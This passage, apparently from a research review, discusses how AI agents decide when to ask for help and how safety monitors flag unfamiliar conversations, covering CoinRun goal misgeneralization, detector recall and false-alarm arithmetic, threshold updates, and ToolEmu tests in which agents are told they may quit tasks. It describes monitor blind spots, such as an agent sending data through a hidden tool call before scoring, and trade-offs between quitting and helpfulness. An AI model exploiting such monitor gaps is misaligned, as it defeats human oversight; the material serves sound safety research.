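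Two simple rules did better. Under the first, the agent asks for help when its most likely action has a probability below a threshold. Under the second, which did best, the agent asks at random with a small fixed probability on every time step, whatever is on the screen. If that probability is 0.5%, the agent asks in about 22% of levels that last 50 steps and about 92% of those that last 500. The agent therefore asks for help mostly when a level is taking unusually long, which is often a sign that it has missed the coin.

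The second rule works only because reaching the wrong goal does no damage in CoinRun, and Plaut notes that it would be of little use otherwise. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

In an earlier version of the study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) returned control to the agent after each piece of advice. When thresholds on the agent's uncertainty about its own actions determined when it asked for help, it asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random on every step did clearly better than these thresholds and about as well as Deep SVDD. The same random rule also did best in the 2026 study, where the baseline was a single random choice per level, so the two sets of results agree better than they first appear to.

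Trinh and colleagues also trained two controllers directly on levels with a moved coin, to see when a well-informed controller would request help. The controller given the game images requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal features requested help less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges rather than the coin.

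They concluded that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin. Training had rewarded reaching the right-hand end, so the agent could ignore the coin without losing reward. If so, a detector that reads only those features could not detect that the coin had moved. The coin does appear in the images, but it covers few pixels, and changes in scenery and monsters can easily hide its change of position.

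CoinRun is one game, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) also found no reliable method across 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. It tested 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of a controller trained with access to the test conditions.

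### Choosing a threshold

A developer using any of these scores has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of which contain a failure that a monitor should catch. At the best published average from MOOD, 45.7% recall at a 1% false positive rate, the monitor would find about 46 of the failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 220 would be genuine. If all 100 failures were of unfamiliar types, the 39.2% average implies that it would find about 39.

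Reviewing all the flags at two minutes each would take about 335 hours. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005% with no loss of recall. Setting a threshold that strict would also require far more data. A developer should expect only about 0.1 of the 2,160 safe conversations to exceed it, and would need roughly 200,000 safe conversations to expect ten.

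Stricter thresholds also reduced the benefit of novelty detection. Feng and colleagues found that at a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both density-based scores raised the published average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, the guard model alone reached 44.1%, close to its 44.8% at 1% with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding the distance therefore cuts false alarms by about half at that recall, as long as the traffic resembles the familiar data. If even 1% of conversations were harmless but as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the extra false alarms would cancel this reduction.

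A score can be useful without being an accurate probability. In experiments on 15 language models, Plaut and colleagues found that the probability a chat model gives to its chosen answer on multiple-choice questions is a poor estimate of how often it is right. But higher probabilities were still associated with correct answers, more strongly in more capable models. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of being correct, but a developer can still use the score after setting a threshold based on real results.

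Danesh and colleagues propose a way to choose a rule for when an agent should ask for help, without needing access to the unfamiliar situations it will face. They train a weak agent on a small part of the training tasks, then let it ask the fully trained agent for help on all of them. The weak agent faces many tasks it has not practised, much as the real agent will in deployment. They compare the candidate rules in this setup and deploy the one that works best. This borrows the idea of hiding situations from a system during training, but uses it only to select a rule. The method requires a rough estimate of how badly the real agent will perform in the new environment, which a developer may not have.

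### Updating after harmless novelty

Any fixed threshold becomes less suitable as users and tasks change. If 2% of the million conversations were in Swahili, the monitor using Mahalanobis distance would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms on those alone. Adding the 20 examples would reduce this to about 1,500. Feng and colleagues recommend this kind of update, in which developers check that unusual conversations are harmless and then add them to the familiar data.

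Checking matters because a harmful conversation added by mistake would make similar ones look familiar. Genuine failures should instead go into the guard model's training data, labelled as unsafe. Each update also changes the scores of ordinary conversations, so the developer has to set the threshold again on a fresh sample of familiar data.

An agent that asks for help can also learn from the answers. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks a mentor when a situation is too unlike those it knows. They proved that its average loss compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks can both approach zero over time, even where some mistakes are irreparable. Like the theorem about fallbacks, the proof assumes a perfect novelty score. It also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The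 moved coin shows that real features can fall far short of these assumptions.

### What to do after a flag

The right response depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed failure. A monitor that only saves flagged conversations for later review can use a low threshold, but it prevents no harm at the time. One that blocks responses can prevent harm, but in the example it would also interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations. If an agent has tools, a monitor that scores only finished conversations may flag a hidden tool call after the agent has sent the data. To prevent this, the monitor would have to score each action before the agent carries it out.

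Asking a person for help resolves the uncertainty best, but as Plaut points out, people are slow and can't answer many agents at once. The agent therefore needs a fallback while it waits. Doing nothing may suit the coffee robot but not a robot holding a pan of boiling water, so the developer has to choose the fallback for each task.

Language-model agents can also abandon a task. In 2025, Vamshi Bonagiri, Plaut and others tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where one language model simulates the tools and another scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Some agents received only a reminder that they could quit, while others received instructions to quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information to act safely. The instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The reminder raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness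 by 0.01.

These agents used no separate novelty score and were not specially trained to quit. The small downside is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quitting. Plaut acknowledges that mentioning safety in the instructions might itself have made the agents more careful, and the researchers had not yet tested a safety prompt without the option to quit.
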